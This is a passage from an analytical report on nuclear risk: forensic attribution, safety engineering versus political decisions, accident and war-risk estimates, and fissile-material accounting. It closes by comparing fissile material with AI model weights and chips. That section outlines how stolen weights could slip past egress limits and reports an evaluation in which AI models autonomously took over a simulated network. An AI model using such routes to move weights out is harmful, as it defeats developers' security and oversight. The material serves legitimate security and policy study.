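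Investigators are likely, but not certain, to identify the source of the material used in a nuclear terrorist attack. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that success is practically guaranteed, because few states could be the supplier and investigators usually solve major terrorist attacks. Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics*, objects that they overlook the black market, where material may change hands many times between its producer and the attacker. The number of suspects also depends on the type of bomb. In 2008 seven countries were known to have exploded plutonium bombs and six more had enough plutonium from power reactors, but over 40 had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon. If the debris contained uranium and matched no reference sample, there would be many suspects.

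**What leaders know** depends on what the United States reveals, and a secret library of samples can't deter a leader who hasn't heard of it. *Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, a Stanford article based on an undergraduate thesis from 2005–06, judged the technology well developed but not foolproof, and found that it deterred little at the time. It expected a better database of nuclear "fingerprints" to change this very little, and recommended publicising existing capabilities and letting other countries help assess the evidence. The 2008 working group put more weight on databases. The two views are compatible, since a database helps investigators directly but affects a foreign leader only if that leader believes it works. For this reason, American officials now hold some debris-collection exercises in public.

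**The expectation of punishment** is weaker than official statements imply. A state able to supply a bomb probably has more, so attacking it would be dangerous. Other governments might also doubt an accusation based on secret American data. But deterrence doesn't require certainty. A leader who saw a one-in-three chance of exposure would be risking the regime's survival for an attack that somebody else controlled.

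The argument fails most clearly over **control of the material**. In 1994 a machinist at a fuel factory near Moscow told police he had carried out three kilograms of weapons-grade uranium hidden in protective gloves. A relative kept it in a refrigerator while looking for buyers. An American official said in 2015 that all of the roughly 20 documented seizures of nuclear explosive material since 1992 had involved material from the former Soviet Union. No threat can deter a government from a theft it doesn't know about. Stealing uranium, unlike copying an AI model, reduces the owner's stock, but the owner needs accurate records to notice, and some Russian plants had no computerised records in the 1990s.

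The prospect of being traced still gives governments a reason to guard the nuclear material they have, but they can no longer guard uranium that disappeared in 1993. If terrorists used that uranium today, its signature would point to the country that made it, whose present leaders might have had nothing to do with the attack.

The threat of punishment may also discourage governments from admitting losses. A prompt warning would help other countries search for the material, but it would also give them evidence against the government that issued the warning. A senior Russian safety official acknowledged in November 2002 that small quantities of nuclear material had disappeared, and Russian officials have since become more reluctant to discuss the subject. Embarrassment and worsening relations with Washington could explain their reluctance equally well. The 2008 working group advised cooperating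 with most of the states to which investigators might trace material. Governments could go further and promise help instead of punishment to any state that reports a theft quickly. But a state that had given material away could then report it stolen, and other governments would need intelligence from inside the country to tell the difference.

Forensics may have more effect on people other than heads of government. A working group of the American Physical Society and AAAS suggested that the specialists a terrorist group has to hire, such as machinists who can work with uranium, might refuse if they expected investigators to find them, at least if they were working for money. The terrorists themselves might want the credit, in which case identification wouldn't deter them. But they fear failure, and tracing a seized sample can help authorities close off their source before they have enough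 for a bomb. The working group admitted that nobody can verify these effects, because deterrence exists only in the minds of the people concerned.

### Weeks in the laboratory, days to retaliate

The working group expected forensics to confirm within about an hour that an explosion was nuclear, and to identify the type of fuel within hours or days, the age and history of the material within a week to several months, and the design of the device within weeks to months. Baxter estimates that a usable answer would take 21 to 90 days, and calls even that optimistic.

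Governments have usually acted sooner. Baxter examined 263 terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004 that killed at least 50 people or injured more than 100. Governments used force or made arrests after an average of 22 days (median 12), and within 30 days in 80 per cent of cases. A president under pressure after a nuclear attack might therefore retaliate before the laboratories had finished their analysis.

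These figures are a rough guide at best. They count arrests as retaliation and exclude cases in which the government responded on the same day. They also measure action against the group that carried out the attack, and attacking a state that might have supplied that group is a much bigger decision.

Slow results do less damage to deterrence than Baxter suggests. A supplier has reason to fear punishment whether it comes after three weeks or three months. The greater danger is acting early and attacking the wrong country. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021) lists preventing mistaken retaliation among the possible uses of forensics. Partial results can help prevent it. Evidence of plutonium, for example, would clear any country that had none. But early findings may need correcting, so leaders would have to resist treating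 the first plausible suspect as the culprit.

### American capability since 2008

The 2008 working group worried most about staffing. Only 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the American national laboratories, and an emergency would require two or three times as many. A third to a half of the existing scientists were likely to retire within 10 to 15 years. The group asked for at least three or four new PhDs a year, and for portable equipment that could save days.

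The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in 2021 that the programme had improved substantially until the end of 2016. In 2017 and 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and a Pentagon agency cut their funding for it, partly because political priorities had changed. The Academies found the programme in the middle of an unplanned reorganisation and warned that its capabilities would deteriorate without steady support.

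Some of the gaps they identified were basic. No single document set out what the whole programme had to be able to do, and agencies had no agreed plan for working together on seized material or an unexploded device. Officials assumed that barriers between secret databases would be lifted in an emergency, but had not shown that this would work. Homeland Security had stopped recruiting students to its graduate fellowships in 2015, partly because one graduate couldn't find a job in the field. Agencies also preferred to pay for individual analyses and leave somebody else to maintain the laboratories. An official had complained to an earlier review that "everyone wants to buy wine by the glass", although the first analysis is expensive if a laboratory has to be built for it.

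On 19 January 2021, while the review was being completed, President Trump signed a memorandum that moved several of Homeland Security's roles to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The reviewers called it a good start.

The NNSA's forensics programme received $62.9 million in each of the fiscal years 2025 and 2026. *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's budget request to Congress, proposes $83.3 million for 2027, an increase of 32 per cent. The department wants to turn laboratory methods into portable tools, train more scientists to respond to an attack, and add samples of new reactor fuels to a national archive of nuclear materials. These plans address several of the weaknesses the two reviews found. The department also says the programme "credibly dissuades" foreign states from helping terrorists obtain nuclear material, even unwittingly, but gives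 no evidence for this.

The same request cuts a separate budget for forensics research by about $7.8 million. The National Academies had warned against treating research as optional. Real cases are rare, so research keeps forensic scientists in practice and available for an emergency.

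## How much of the fall in nuclear risk was due to engineering

The evidence is too thin to say what percentage of the fall in nuclear risk was due to engineering, because safeguards succeed when nothing happens. Nobody can count the attacks that nuclear forensics deterred, for example. The evidence does support some rougher judgements. Engineers did most to lower the chance that a crash or fire would set off a warhead, while political orders did most to reduce the number of crashes. Most arms control treaties needed both good instruments and willing governments. Engineers also made false warnings easier to catch, but neither the United States nor Russia has made the political decision to give up launch on warning.

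### Why shares of credit mislead

The counterfactual contribution of a measure is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a test ban needs both reliable monitoring and governments willing to stop testing. If either were missing, there would be no ban, so each contributed 100 per cent of the benefit. These contributions add up to 200 per cent, so they can't be read as shares of the total.

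Backups produce the opposite result. If either of two switches would have blocked a stray current, removing only one would have changed nothing. Each switch therefore has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though the weapon might have exploded if both had been missing.

Credit can also depend on the order in which measures are introduced. If bombers had ten serious accidents a decade, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear explosion, the risk would be about 1 per cent a decade. Grounding the bombers would prevent nine of the ten accidents, while new switches would cut the chance of an explosion in each accident to one in a million.

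| Order of adoption | Risk removed by grounding | Risk removed by switches |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers grounded first | 90% | just under 10% |
| Switches fitted first | 0.09% | 99.9% |

The United States ended airborne alert in 1968, nine years before it fielded its first bomb with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), the design built around strong and weak links. This order of events suggests that politicians deserve more of the credit than engineers. However, one could fairly argue that ENDS would have protected the bombers if they had kept flying.

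Forecasts of the effects of future policies overlap in a similar way. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how much each of six policies would reduce the risk that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median reductions add up to 94 per cent, but their median for all six policies together was 50 per cent. If each policy independently cut the risk that the others left, the total reduction would be about 65 per cent, so the experts may have expected some policies to reduce the same risks. However, medians from separate questions don't always add up to the median for the combination. The superforecasters' medians nearly did, with a sum of 43 per cent and a median of 42 per cent for all six policies together.

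### The measures compared

| Measure | Route to disaster | Available | Adopted | Decision needed | Could one state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDS | Accident | 1972 | From 1977; 52% of the US stockpile by 1990 | Funding and the services' consent | Yes |
| Ending airborne alert | Accident | At any time | 1968 | An order to the Air Force | Yes |
| Coded locks (PALs) | Unauthorised use | About 1961 | Ordered in 1962; some weapons in Europe still without them in 1974 | A presidential order that the military opposed | Yes |
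| Separate test centre for NORAD | False warning | Requested before November 1979 | After that month's false alarm | Funding | Yes |
| Shared warning centre in Moscow | False warning | Agreed in 2000 | Never opened | Action by both governments | No |
| Satellite counts of launchers | Arms racing | 1960 | Treaty limits in 1972 | Agreement on limits | Only the photography |
| Seismic checks on a full test ban | Arms racing | Late 1960s, by the US standard of 1963 | Treaty signed in 1996, not in force | Willingness to stop testing | Only the monitoring from outside |
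| Inspections at missile bases and factories | Arms racing | No major invention needed | From 1987 | Consent to foreign inspectors | No |
| Radiation detectors at Russian borders | Theft | Existing technology | From 1998 | Russian consent | No |

Verification needed at least two governments, because a country can collect evidence alone but can't create the limit that the evidence is meant to check. Safety devices and locks needed only one, which helps explain why the United States could make its warheads safer even when relations with Moscow were at their worst. But a government that acts alone protects only its own weapons. American strong links didn't make Soviet warheads safer, and a false alarm in either country could have started a war that destroyed both.

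Even measures that a country could take alone were sometimes slow, as the spread of ENDS shows. The fastest decisions followed incidents that alarmed the public. The Air Force ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, and NORAD got its test centre after simulated missiles appeared on its live displays. An engineer with a finished design may therefore have to wait for an accident before anyone funds it.

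### The engineers' case

Devices can protect people when orders and procedures fail, as they did at Malmstrom air base in Montana during the Cuban missile crisis. Scott Sagan describes the episode in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a debate with his fellow political scientist Kenneth Waltz. Officers at the base broke the safety rules by rigging their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately and independently. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not find out. A lock whose code the officers didn't have might have stopped them.

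No order could have prevented the accident at Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980 either. A repairman in a missile silo dropped a heavy wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person. According to Weaver, crews recovered the warhead intact. A safety device works even if nobody knows there is an emergency. In 2008 a maintenance team found that a fire had burned unnoticed inside a Minuteman silo in Wyoming five days earlier.

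Most of the weapons involved in accidents lacked the most admired safety devices. ENDS entered service in 1977, only three years before the Damascus accident, which Weaver, writing in 2014, lists as the most recent nuclear weapon accident. Almost all the weapons that survived crashes and fires therefore did so without strong links. Removable cores, one-point safety, simpler switches and luck protected them. Much of that is engineering too, so the clean record still counts in the engineers' favour. But it provides little evidence about ENDS, which is better understood as insurance against accidents since 1977.

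The same applies to locks. Before 1977, Minuteman crews did not need a secret code from higher command to launch a missile. No crew launched one without authority in those years, although nobody knows how often someone was tempted.

Forecasters also doubt that accidents contribute much to the risk of a very large war. The median participant in the survey by Williams and colleagues would not change their forecast of a catastrophe if they knew that a weapon would explode accidentally by 2030. About 15 per cent would lower it, because the accident might frighten governments into action. The median forecast would triple, however, after an inadvertent launch, which is one ordered in the mistaken belief that an attack is under way. The survey counts only events that kill at least 10 million people as catastrophes, which makes accident prevention look less valuable than it is, since a single warhead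 could destroy a city and kill fewer people than that.

### The case for political decisions

In the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 remained in January 2026, about 83 per cent fewer. A dismantled warhead can't explode in a fire or be launched by a rogue officer. Harold Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was "becoming safer and more reliable simply because we are retiring older weapons". Mello, who quotes this testimony, adds that the retirements and new handling rules resolved most of the Drell panel's concerns without the dozens of nuclear tests and tens of billions of dollars that the panel's full programme would have required.

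Ending airborne alert was even simpler. It took no new technology to keep the bombers on the ground, where they couldn't collide with tankers or break up in flight. Kennedy and Khrushchev's search for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis wasn't a result of engineering either.

Warhead totals are a poor measure of the risk of war, though. A leader who believes a false warning can start a nuclear war with 5,000 warheads as easily as with 30,000. The risk depends more on how many missiles are ready to launch, how much time the leader has to decide and how hostile the other side seems. Even for accidents, the total matters less than what people do with the weapons, because a warhead in a bunker is much safer than one on a bomber. If crews handled the remaining weapons as before, an 83 per cent cut would reduce the risk of an accidental explosion by about 83 per cent. A design that really lowered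 the chance of an explosion from one in 1,000 accidents to one in a million would reduce that risk by 99.9 per cent.

The end of the Cold War also made war less likely and made governments willing to give up weapons, so risk and arsenals would have fallen together even if the cuts had done nothing to prevent war. Williams and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their survey, where a participant might lower their forecast after an arms control agreement because it is a sign that relations have improved, without thinking that the agreement itself reduces the risk.

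Political gains are easier to reverse than a switch built into a warhead. In January 2026, military stockpiles held about 9,745 warheads for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number available for use had risen for nine years in a row. The world total is still far below its peak, largely because governments retired weapons decades ago.

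Leaders in a crisis can restrain only the actions they know about. In October 1962, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg air base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. According to Sagan, nobody responsible considered that Soviet intelligence might learn of the warheads and mistake the test for an attack. On 28 October, NORAD received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack, and officers discovered the mistake only when nothing exploded. Kennedy and Khrushchev deserve credit for avoiding war, but they were also lucky.

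### Instruments and agreements that needed each other

Arms control offers the best evidence that engineering and politics are complements, meaning that each is more useful with the other. By the late 1960s, seismologists could meet the old American standard for verifying a test ban, yet the superpowers kept testing. In 1972, Washington and Moscow had satellites that could count launchers and also wanted to limit them, and they reached an agreement. The satellites still work in 2026, but New START has expired, so there is no limit to verify.

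Some successes needed only engineering or only politics, however. The 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives removed weapons without any verification, and ending airborne alert needed no instruments. ENDS needed money from Congress, but if every budget vote counts as politics, then every device depends on politics, and calling the two complements doesn't explain why some devices arrived sooner than others. Some measures are also partly substitutes. Mello argued against expensive redesigns because making weapons safer in a crash achieved less once bombers stopped flying with them.

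For a funder, asking what is missing is more useful than asking how much engineering contributed. In 1958, more seismology research could help the test-ban negotiators, but a decade later what was missing was a decision to stop testing.

### When safeguards create new dangers

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily follow. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, leaving little slack to correct a mistake. Podvig (2014) complains that people apply these ideas to almost any complicated system, but thinks they fit the control of nuclear weapons.

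Sagan extended the theory in *The Limits of Safety*. Military units have goals that compete with safety, such as readiness and promotion. After an accident, senior officers find it easier to blame an operator than to change a procedure, so operators learn to hide mistakes. Backups may also make a system harder to understand and create a hidden fault that disables several safeguards at once.

His best example comes from Thule. Strategic Air Command planned to launch its bombers if the radar there detected missiles. But if the link went dead, officers wouldn't know whether equipment had failed or an attack had begun. NORAD therefore installed sensors at Thule that would report a nuclear explosion. Strategic Air Command wanted its own confirmation, so it kept a B-52 circling above the base. The plane carried hydrogen bombs because it was part of the airborne alert force. If it had crashed and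 a bomb had exploded, the safeguard would have produced false evidence of a Soviet attack. Even after the government ended airborne alert, the command still planned to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applied the same reasoning to the extra guards that American nuclear facilities sought after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring a traitor, each guard may rely on the others to act, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

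The size of these effects matters a great deal, as Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed with Sagan's own example. A single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's version, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance because people shirk. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's chance by 0.85 for each additional guard. If *n* guards act independently and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of them stops the attack is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

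| Guards | Sagan's assumption | Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and a sixth makes the whole force useless. Under Bunn's assumption, protection improves up to the fifth guard and then declines slowly. No public data showed which assumption was more accurate, but Bunn pointed out that facilities could collect such data from the mock attacks they already staged. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to test a new safeguard, but it doesn't show that safeguards generally backfire.

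Perrow's argument applies better to warning systems than to warheads. The false alarm of June 1980, which began with a routine line check, is the sort of failure he described. A strong link is different because it works in an accident without anyone having to make a decision. Adding one may make the weapon less reliable, but it creates few new ways for the weapon to explode.

Safer weapons may encourage riskier behaviour. Sagan supports sharing safety technology with new nuclear states if it doesn't make their forces readier for use. He warns that the help could be "highly counterproductive" if it convinces them that they can safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He would prefer them to keep small arsenals of disassembled weapons, stored away from the missiles and under civilian control. Coded locks similarly made generals more willing to disperse their weapons. A government can limit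 this danger by deciding how it will deploy its weapons before it installs new safety devices.

Waltz is more optimistic, and argues that new nuclear states have every incentive to look after their weapons, as the older ones did when their forces were crude. Sagan replies that a government's interests don't determine what its military units do, and the officers at Malmstrom are evidence for this. But his theory may be too pessimistic about the outcome. He concedes, in the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, that the American military did better "than we should have reasonably expected".

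### What 32 accidents can show

None of the 32 American accidents on the official list caused a nuclear explosion. If each had the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the probability of getting through all 32 is (1 − *p*)³². Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest value of *p* that the record can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 0.089

The record is therefore compatible with a risk of about 9 per cent per accident, roughly 90,000 times the official limit of one in a million. The true figure was probably far lower, but the evidence for this comes from physics and tests of the parts rather than the record.

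Even the 9 per cent upper bound depends on treating the accidents as alike, when they differed widely. Five happened in 1950, when bombs still had removable cores, so they are not evidence about the safety of later designs. If only 16 of the 32 accidents involved a complete weapon, the upper bound would rise to 17 per cent. A simple count also leaves out how close each weapon came to a nuclear explosion. According to Parker Jones, three of four safety mechanisms failed at Goldsboro. That is more worrying than a crash that damaged none of them, but the two are counted the same way.

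Estimates from the time don't provide a better baseline. Weaver cites an early Pentagon study whose figures for bombs carried on aircraft implied a one in five chance each decade that a hydrogen bomb would explode by accident, and near certainty that an atomic bomb would. Neither happened, which could be because precautions prevented the explosions or because the estimates were too high.

### Published estimates of the risk

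RAND, an American research institute, found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Outside researchers have tried to provide one. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman insists on giving the risk per year, because "the probability of a nuclear war" means nothing without a period of time. Barrett and colleagues quote an estimate of his that extrapolates from the frequency of past crises.

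Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree in which a false warning arises, officers fail to dismiss it in time and a leader decides to launch. They used American false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 and assumed the Russian rates were similar. Their most likely estimate for the frequency of crises was about one every 50 years. They then ran the model 10,000 times, varying the uncertain numbers.

| Source | Event | Estimate |
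|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false warning | Median 0.9% a year; 90% range 0.02% to 7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, if leaders believe alarms only in a crisis | The same | Median 0.3% a year; 90% range 0.001% to 5% |
| Hellman | US–Russian nuclear war by any route | About 1% a year |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Inadvertent nuclear attack by 2030 | 1.3%, or roughly 0.2% a year |
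| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 0.1%, or roughly 0.02% a year |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Accidental explosion by 2030 | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | 0.05% |

We can't tell from the historical record which estimate is best. Barrett and colleagues assume that the warning systems in their model had operated for 37 years without causing a war. That outcome would be likely whether the annual risk was 0.9 per cent (a 72 per cent chance) or 0.02 per cent (a 99 per cent chance). At the 95 per cent level, 37 years without such a war rule out only annual risks above about 8 per cent.

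The most important number in the model, the probability that leaders would launch after a serious false warning, is also among the least certain. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every value from zero to one as equally likely, then adjusted for past cases. They knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, Yeltsin's in 1995. He did not launch, but with that starting point, one such case still leaves an average estimate of one in three. Assuming at the start that leaders are very reluctant to launch would give a much lower risk of war from the same history.

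None of these studies estimates the risk both before and after the main safeguards arrived, so we can't use them to tell how far it fell or why. They are more useful for comparing possible next steps. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders then have more time to recognise a false alarm. This requires no new weapon or sensor, but each country would need a credible way to confirm where the other's submarines were.

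The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues estimated that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would reduce nuclear risk by 25 per cent, more than any other single measure. They gave it only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. Those who were pessimistic cited tensions between the governments that would have to join.

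## Scarce material and copyable software

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so governments can limit the weapons by guarding those two metals. A trained AI model's abilities, by contrast, come from its weights, a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy. But producing that file takes thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects. The case for controlling AI as governments have controlled nuclear weapons depends largely on those chips.

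### Why fissile material can be controlled

Weapons-grade uranium is usually at least 90 per cent uranium-235, far more than natural uranium contains. Separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this step the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. Plutonium forms inside reactors, but a plant has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Baker writes that designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple.

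Theft can also show up in the accounts, because the owner can weigh what is left and measure its radiation at close range.

IAEA inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to make them. They plan their work around the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 per cent uranium-235). These figures allow for losses in manufacturing, so a bomb can contain less.

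The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, or in one to three months if it started from spent fuel. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the matching goals for inspectors, who should detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month if the material is ready for use and within three months if it is still in spent fuel.

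### A plutonium plant's annual accounts

In a store of sealed containers, inspectors can count the containers, and the count should match the records exactly. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, is harder to check. The plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid, and some of it sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. The plant's accountants therefore calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

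MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The Rokkasho plant in Japan, which was already 25 years behind schedule in late 2022, should separate 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to SRS Watch (2023). If it started a year with 500 kilograms, took in 6,600, shipped 6,550 and ended with 520, the MUF would be 7,100 − 7,070, or 30 kilograms, nearly four significant quantities.

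This shortfall would not prove theft. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1 per cent, or 66 kilograms here, when a plant of this type closes its accounts. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, inspectors can raise an alarm only when the material unaccounted for exceeds 1.645 × 66, or about 109 kilograms. Stealing 8 kilograms would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to just over 6 per cent. The chance would reach 95 per cent only if a thief took 3.29 × 66, or about 217 kilograms, enough for 27 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Lyman cites a similar calculation for Rokkasho by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which gave 246 kilograms.

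If the plant closed its accounts every month, only 550 kilograms would pass through between checks, and on the same assumptions the smallest detectable loss would fall to about 18 kilograms. But the plant would have to interrupt its work each time to measure its stock, and plutonium stuck in the equipment would cause errors that don't shrink when checks are more frequent.

Real plants have had such discrepancies. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, the shortfall had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The operator spent $100 million removing and cleaning old equipment and installing new equipment, and announced in 1996 that less than 10 kilograms remained unexplained. At the British plant Thorp, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accountants saw the first signs of trouble, because several of the plant's safety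 instruments were malfunctioning. The plutonium had apparently stayed on site in both cases, but a theft would have looked much the same for a long time. Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts with seals, surveillance and samples from the surroundings.

Even good accounts cover only the sites a country declares. Baker notes that the IAEA's early system repeatedly missed secret facilities and that Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections. These failures led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

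Most weapons material is outside the international safeguards system. At the beginning of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by IPFM, an independent group of experts. Less than 8 tonnes of the uranium was under safeguards, and about 165 tonnes of the plutonium was under safeguards or some other monitoring. The nuclear powers mostly guard their own stocks, and other governments have to trust them.

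### Turning warheads into reactor fuel

The largest reduction in weapons uranium came from a commercial deal. In 1991 Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that Russia dilute uranium from its warheads and sell it as fuel for American power stations. *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, describes how Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with a gas of uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. Between 1995 and 2013 the plants converted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into about 15,200 tonnes of fuel.

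If the weapons uranium was 90 per cent uranium-235, it contained 450 tonnes of that isotope, and the other 14,700 tonnes of the mixture contributed about 220 tonnes more. The mixture was therefore 4.4 per cent uranium-235, within the 4 to 5 per cent that power stations use. Anyone who wanted to make a bomb from this fuel would first have to enrich it again.

American monitors did not need to see a warhead or learn how one worked to check the dilution. They measured the flow and enrichment of the uranium in three pipes, two leading into the mixing point and one leading out. At first they visited the plants, and later they installed instruments that sent data remotely.

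The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Caitlin Hayden* (2013) describes the fuel as coming from 20,000 Russian warheads. NNSA, the American agency that monitored the dilution, more cautiously calls the 500 tonnes "equivalent to about 20,000 nuclear weapons". This is exactly 25 kilograms per weapon, so the figure appears to have been calculated from the tonnage rather than counted from dismantled warheads.

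The deal nearly collapsed over payment. In 1996 Congress privatised the American company that bought the fuel and restricted its sales of natural uranium, so the company could no longer pay for part of each delivery. Shipments stopped for more than six months before the two governments resolved the problem in 1999. Both sides had commercial reasons to continue. Russia may have earned as much as $17 billion, and the fuel met about a third of American reactors' need for enrichment services, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). When nationalists in the Russian parliament called the deal a threat to national security, Rybachenkov, then at the foreign ministry, replied that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes. The dilution therefore did more to prevent uranium theft than to weaken Russia's arsenal.

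Other programmes removed smaller amounts from more places. Former US senator Sam Nunn said that 52 countries had weapons-usable material in 1992, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2*. NTI's staff profile *Scott A. Roecker* puts the number at 22 today. Since 1996, the NNSA has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, according to *U.S. Removes All Enriched Uranium from Venezuela's RV-1 Reactor*. The latest removal was about 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a reactor that had been shut since the early 1990s, according to Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026).

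Progress has since slowed or reversed. NTI's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports the first fall in the median security score of countries with weapons-usable material. In 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium, and Russia formally left a joint agreement on disposing of it. France has said it will use material from its retired warheads to make new ones if necessary.

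### The same questions asked of AI

Each property that makes fissile material controllable can be compared with a counterpart in AI, but the result differs between model weights and chips.

| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making | Needs large, specialised plants | Needs thousands of chips, or fewer if the developer can imitate an existing model | Needs advanced factories that few firms have |
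| Copying | Impossible | Exact and almost free | Impossible without a factory |
| Moving | By vehicle | Over a network or on a disk | By vehicle, though customers can also rent chips in another country |
| Detecting a loss | The owner has less | The owner has as much as before | The owner has fewer |
| Recalling | Possible if found | Practically impossible after publication | Possible if found |
| Tracing | Isotopes and impurities | Comparison with the original, or a mark added in advance | Serial numbers |

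Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy a file of that size over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes, and the owner would still have the original. The accounting used at plutonium plants, which looks for missing material, would not reveal such a theft. The owner would have to notice the intruder or the unusual traffic.

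The large size of a model's weights helps defenders because the file takes time to copy over a network. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. At one megabit a second, a terabyte would take 93 days to copy out. A thief could shorten this by rounding the weights to make the file smaller, and an insider could avoid the network altogether by using a pocket-sized disk.

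Break-ins are also getting cheaper. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, but nobody was defending it, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result doesn't show that these models could steal weights from a well-defended laboratory, but it does suggest that a skill which used to require a team of experts may soon be widely available. Developers have to protect their weights against thieves who have that skill.

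### Published, leaked and imitated models

Theft matters only if the owner wants to keep the weights secret, and some developers publish theirs. Researchers can inspect and adapt these "open-weight" models, and companies can run them without depending on a supplier. But publication can't be undone. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but could not delete those already on private computers. By contrast, uranium that Venezuela received decades ago could still be collected in 2026, because it was all in one reactor.

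A competitor can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this with its own models, training smaller ones on about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model. One of the smaller models solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8 per cent. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, the method it had used for R1, the model reached only 47 per cent and the training cost more.

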